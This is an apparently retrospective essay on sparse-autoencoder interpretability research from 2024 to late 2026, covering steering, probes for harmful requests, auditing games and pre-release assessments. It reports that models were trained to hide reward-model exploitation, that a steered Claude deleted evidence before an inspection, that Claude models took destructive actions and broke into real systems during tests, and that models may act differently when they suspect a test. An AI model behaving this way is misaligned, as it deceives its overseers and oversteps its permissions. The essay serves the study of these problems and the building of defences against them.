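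A better argument for SAEs is that nobody has to choose the concepts in advance. The researchers had not expected to find an internal-conflict feature at work in the forgetting example. They also cited a network trained on the board game Othello. Researchers had first looked for representations of black and white pieces, but the network instead tracked whether a piece belonged to the player about to move. John Pressman argued, in a comment Mowshowitz endorsed, that anyone who trains a steering vector imposes their own concepts on the model, which is fine for control but reveals little about the concepts the model itself uses. Nanda thought much of the dispute came from a misunderstanding. Many of the people most excited by Golden Gate Claude had never seen steering before, and critics who called it "steering with extra steps" were responding to that excitement, while the paper's main purpose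 was to understand SAEs and show that they scaled.

### Names and false alarms

Robert Aizi (2024), in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, welcomed the results but worried about naming features after the texts that activate them most strongly, which he compared to calling water "the drowning liquid". He estimated by eye from the paper's chart that under 10% of the Golden Gate Bridge feature's activations were strong enough for the name to fit. In a typical passage where the feature was active, the bridge was irrelevant by Anthropic's own scoring.

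This hardly matters for steering, because researchers set the feature far above its normal range, but an alarm has to work with ordinary activations. If a company shut down an AI whenever its code-error feature became active, it would get many false alarms, and raising the threshold would let some real errors through. A commenter on *EIS XIII* had noticed that a feature for AI risk sometimes activated only weakly on text that was plainly about AI risk, so a higher threshold would miss that text. Burget would trust only features above roughly 0.3 to 0.4 on the paper's activation scale, and doubted that a "Rwanda" feature deserved its name if it did not activate on the word "Rwanda". One of Aizi's co-authors, like Templeton and colleagues, gave more weight to strong activations, but conceded that weak ones still count.

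Aizi also asked whether SAEs reliably find the features that matter. He took 22 safety-relevant features that the paper lists for the smallest SAE and found counterparts for only seven in its list for the largest. The lists are not exhaustive, which weakens this evidence. One commenter was 80% confident that a full search of the largest SAE would find at least some of the missing features.

### Other press coverage

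Casper suspected Anthropic of orchestrating the New York Times article that appeared alongside the paper, though he credited it with helpful criticism of the work's limitations. Roose (2024), in *Artificial intelligence black boxes just got a little less mysterious*, a syndicated version of that article, correctly described the sycophancy experiment as amplification and noted that other researchers had found similar phenomena. Unlike Perrigo, he also included an outside view, from Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had reviewed a summary of the research. Andreas called it a hopeful sign that large-scale interpretability might be possible. Mowshowitz considered the coverage reasonably accurate but worried that it made the progress look greater than it was.

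Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) quoted no outside researcher either, but it put the main caveats under the heading "Yes, but" and quoted the researchers' admission that they did not know how many features there were. It added that each model might need its own catalogue of features, and warned that people with bad intentions could use the same controls to make a model more dangerous. The scam-email experiment illustrates that risk, which Perrigo did not mention.

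## What became of the safety hopes, from June 2024 to December 2026

Five months after the TIME article, Anthropic tested one of the article's central claims, that researchers can improve a model's behaviour by turning features up or down. It steered Claude 3 Sonnet with each of 29 features related to social bias and political ideology, at strengths between −20 and 20. Anthropic then gave the steered model multiple-choice tests of general knowledge, medical knowledge, social bias, and attitudes to abortion and immigration.

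Steering at strengths between −5 and 5 did little damage to the model's knowledge, whichever feature the researchers used. Outside that range, the model's scores fell sharply. If the May paper used the same scale, steering had impaired the model in several of that paper's best-known demonstrations, including the Golden Gate Bridge one at 10.

Within the safe range, steering changed both the intended answers and others. Moving the "gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%, although the feature does not necessarily activate on text about age. A feature for anti-abortion views changed the answers on immigration by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for a feature about immigration. Anthropic explained that researchers name a feature after the text that activates it, and its effect on the output may not match.

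Perrigo had written that suppressing a feature for bias changes the model's behaviour. The gender result partly supports him, because the bias score was lower with the feature turned down than with it turned up. But the best results came from amplifying two features, one for neutrality and one for considering multiple perspectives, which reduced all nine kinds of social bias in the test. At a setting of 5, the multiple-perspectives feature cut the age bias score by 17% and the overall score by about 3%, with no loss of accuracy on the bias test. In a small side experiment, Anthropic found that written instructions had about as much effect as steering, with similar side effects.

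### Steering against simpler methods

Other researchers soon found the same trade-off. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes an attempt to strengthen a model's refusals, which is close to the jailbreak defence Perrigo had mentioned. Amplifying refusal features made Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, harder to jailbreak, but the model also refused more harmless requests and scored lower on standard benchmarks.

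In 2025, Wu and colleagues introduced AxBench, a benchmark for comparing steering methods. The model has to answer an ordinary request while working in a given concept, such as baseball. GPT-4o then gives the answer 0, 1 or 2 points each for fluency, for following the request and for including the concept, and the final score is the harmonic mean of the three. An answer with 2, 2 and 1 gets 3 ÷ (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. A zero on any of the three makes the final score zero, so an answer that discusses baseball but ignores the request gets no points. Telling the model to include the concept worked best, and steering with SAE features also scored lower than several other simple methods.

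Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argued that this was partly due to bad labels. Wu and colleagues had used labels that a language model wrote and one steering strength for every feature. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched features to users' tags on posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, kept the 50 best matches, and tuned the strength for each. With these changes, SAE steering came close to LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning, but was still not fully competitive with prompting.

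That is a real improvement, but the method now needs labelled data, so it loses much of what made SAEs attractive. It also starts from the features that work and finds concepts to match them, while a company worried about fraud has to start from the concept and may find that no good feature exists for it. Prompting had an advantage in this comparison because developers train chat models to follow instructions. A test in which the model is asked to mention baseball is weak evidence about a model that is concealing something.

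### Detecting harmful requests

The TIME article also raised the hope of detecting problems from inside a model. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of whether SAE features could detect harmful intent in users' prompts. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts using Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. Some prompts wrapped a harmful request in a jailbreak, while others contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as counting its words. The researchers then tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts from different sources, with jailbreaks and innocent tasks that were not in the training data.

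A linear probe, which needs no SAE, scored above 0.999 on the new prompts, where 1 means that it ranks every harmful prompt above every harmless one. Single SAE features did much worse. Combinations of features could match the probe on familiar prompts but fell behind on new ones, and training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. The researchers had expected SAEs to do better on the new prompts, because a detector built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidents of the training data.

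Part of the reason was that an SAE's reconstruction loses some information. When the team trained a linear probe on the reconstruction instead of the original activations, the probe's score on the new prompts dropped by 0.04 to 0.05. Some of the information about harmful intent was therefore in the reconstruction error, which Anthropic's steering experiments had added back.

SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its own data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers fixed this before training the final detectors, and the fix helped the linear probe too. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found that simpler tools could also uncover such flaws. Smith and colleagues decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority, and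 guessed that the field had invested too much in it.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the experiment did not really test SAEs. He argued that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not yield a better detector, because a classifier that uses a few sensible concepts does not necessarily generalise better than one that uses all the available information. Another commenter pointed out that the labels reflected a human idea of harm, which might differ slightly from the model's own. On this view, a fairer test would be to predict what the model does next, such as whether it refuses.

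One of the DeepMind researchers answered that the probing result was only one of several reasons, and that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped, it "should not be this hard to find good use cases". Marks accepted that people who had counted on a complete and accurate list of a model's features had good reason to change their minds, but he had never expected that much. He saw most of SAEs' value in cases where nobody can collect the labelled examples a probe needs. For instance, it may be very hard to gather data that separates a model that reports what it believes from one that reports what it thinks the user believes.

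Marks's objection is sound for perfect SAEs, but existing SAEs lose information in reconstruction. And companies do need to detect harmful requests.

The jailbreak defences that companies later deployed fit the DeepMind result. In early 2025 Anthropic introduced Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that screen Claude's inputs and outputs without examining its activations. In January 2026 it described a version that needs less computation, in which a linear probe on Claude's activations screens exchanges first and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. Google DeepMind reported the same month that it had put probes against misuse into Gemini. Activations now help to stop jailbreaks, as Perrigo's article had suggested they might, but these systems detect and block misuse instead of suppressing features, and they depend on labelled examples, not a dictionary of concepts.

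### From features to circuits

The day after DeepMind's post, Anthropic published two papers on how features work together. The new method traced circuits, which are chains of features that activate one another between a prompt and an answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) described circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku for arithmetic, translation and other tasks. When a user gave a wrong hint on a hard maths problem, the researchers could see the model working backwards from the hint and inventing steps to reach it. They also traced one jailbreak from start to finish, which gave a good explanation of that jailbreak but no defence against others. Features for grammar and consistency had pushed Claude to complete its sentence before it could refuse, even though it had already detected the danger.

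Perrigo covered the work for TIME in *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, which opened with an example of rhyming. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for possible rhymes were active before it began the second line, though the researchers had expected it to look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the line ended in "habit". When they suppressed the feature for the rhyming sound, it ended in "jaguar".

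This was stronger evidence than the steering examples of 2024, because the researchers had set out to show that Claude did not plan ahead and found that it did. Perrigo also described the Golden Gate Bridge experiment, which he had left out the year before. He now called the method a "microscope" instead of a scan, but otherwise framed it much as before, again quoting only Olah and Anthropic and leaving the main caveats until near the end. He stated them plainly: the field was "still in its infancy", the method captured only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and a researcher needed a few hours to understand what it showed for a prompt of a few dozen words. These limits are hard to reconcile with his statement earlier in the article that the tool showed "in perfect HD" which neurons, features and circuits were active. He also left out Anthropic's warning that some of the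 mechanisms might be artefacts of the method.

### Looking for a hidden objective

In 2024 Olah had hoped to distinguish models that are safe from models that only appear safe. Earlier in March 2025, Anthropic had published an exercise on that problem. Its researchers trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models, the automatic graders that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams who did not know the objective had to find it. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the three teams with access to the model's weights and samples of its training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed.

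SAE features helped, since features for appeasing the graders were visible in a model that was reluctant to admit its goal. It is less clear how much they helped, because the successful teams also had training data. Marks, who worked on the exercise, later said that searching those documents by meaning had proved a good alternative to SAEs. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* adds that human auditors cannot play the same game twice, so it is hard to measure which tool led to success.

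Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Their version had learned to recommend films for no reason, write numbers with needless decimal places and exploit dozens of other supposed biases. After it was trained to conceal this, it almost never disclosed it when questioned. One SAE feature was active during many of these tricks, which suggested a common cause. But in the original Llama, the same feature responded mostly to chemistry and other technical text, so an auditor reading its label would have had little reason to suspect anything. The researchers did not know whether finding the feature would have revealed the model's objective.

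Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, measured how often an AI agent could find a model's hidden behaviour. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained each in four ways, making 56 models. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and could offer up to ten guesses. With ordinary conversation alone, it found the hidden behaviour about 37% of the time. The best tools raised this above 50% without looking inside the model, by using a second AI to write a wide variety of prompts and collecting the answers. SAEs gave only limited help on average.

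One exception was a model that quietly argued against AI regulation, which the agent missed every time without SAEs under one form of training. With SAEs, the agent saw that features for AI governance and regulatory frameworks were unusually active on 50 generic prompts, guessed that the model had odd opinions on the subject, and confirmed it by asking. Supporters of SAEs have this kind of discovery in mind when they say that nobody has to choose the concepts in advance. In other cases the agent did not pick out the useful feature from a long list, so part of the shortfall may be due to the agent.

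### Features in assessments before release

By September 2025, Anthropic was using similar methods on models it was about to sell. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report released with that model, discusses how the model often remarked that it was probably being tested, and so might have behaved well for that reason.

Researchers identified internal directions associated with tests and fake scenarios, some from SAE features and some from contrasting pairs of sentences, and suppressed them. In one scenario, Claude played an AI assistant at a company that had been leaking confidential techniques to students, and it had a chance to delete the evidence before an inspection. Claude normally refused, but it deleted the files when the researchers suppressed one of the directions.

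The effect varied a great deal from test to test:

- On invented scenarios designed to tempt the model, misbehaviour increased but did not exceed the rate of about 11% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.
- On 50 prompts offering a chance to sabotage research, it rose from zero to one or a few cases. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in over 40%.
- On a test involving financial crime, it stayed at zero.

Anthropic concluded that awareness of being tested explained part of the model's good behaviour. Another possible explanation is that suppressing a direction made the model reason less well, although in a separate set of simulated conversations the strongest effects were much larger than those of suppressing random features. When the researchers used the features to predict whether an earlier version of the model would misbehave, without altering the model, the predictions were barely better than chance.

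This was still the closest anyone had come to what Olah described in TIME. The researchers asked whether a commercial model was as safe as it looked, and got a partial answer they could not have got from its words alone. The answer was uncomfortable, because turning down the model's features for suspicion made it behave worse.

Such work has since become a regular part of Anthropic's assessments. In February 2026 Anthropic tried SAE features, circuit tracing and "activation oracles" (language models that answer questions about another model's activations) as practical tools on Claude Opus 4.6. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods used on Claude Mythos Preview that spring, lists features for "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". In its June system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete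 a user's task, and that its internal activity indicated awareness that these actions crossed a line. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published at the end of that month, reports that internal patterns in the model largely distinguished tests from real use and had so far had modest effects on its behaviour.

Despite the assessments, Claude models still behaved in unexpected ways. Over the summer, Anthropic disclosed that they had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing those incidents as the reason.

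### Amodei's 2027 goal and the field in late 2026

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei again compared interpretability to an MRI scan and set Anthropic the goal of using it to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. In early December 2026, that goal is still some way off. On AuditBench, where researchers planted the problems themselves, no tool found many more than half of them.

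Academic doubts about the 2024 results have also persisted. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) re-examined Anthropic's claims about extracting and steering features in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, a title that illustrates how a feature with a neat label can activate on something unrelated. In May 2026, two years after Anthropic published "Scaling Monosemanticity", Templeton and colleagues posted it on arXiv, where researchers in the field usually share papers. In the abstract, they still acknowledge a lack of rigorous ways to check whether the features faithfully capture what the model computes.

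Anthropic has also turned to methods that produce words instead of numbered features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in plain English and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the second copy succeeds, the description must have carried much of the information. During the assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model took a situation for a test without saying so. They also helped agents find a planted problem without seeing the training data, which answers one of the doubts about the 2025 exercise. Because training rewards good reconstructions rather than true descriptions, the researchers checked their findings by other means. In July, Anthropic's *A global workspace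 in language models* (2026) described a small set of internal patterns, each tied to a word, that show which concepts are active in Claude but absent from its output.

On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey, who had led the steering experiments in the 2024 paper, announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team was changing direction. The team had long aimed to understand models completely by breaking them into parts. It now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved and monitoring it for unstated intentions.

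A sceptic can fairly read this as a retreat. The team's main aim is no longer a complete inventory of features, which Perrigo's article described as too expensive, and the tools that have proved most useful since are often simpler than SAEs or do not look inside the model. Most of the encouraging results also come from Anthropic's work on models whose internals outsiders cannot inspect. But the shift also reflects demand. Lindsey wrote that investigators of the 2026 incidents often needed to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Reading what a model writes is therefore becoming a less dependable way to check on it. This strengthens Perrigo's 2024 argument for looking inside models, even though the method he described has proved to be only a modest part of how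 researchers do so.
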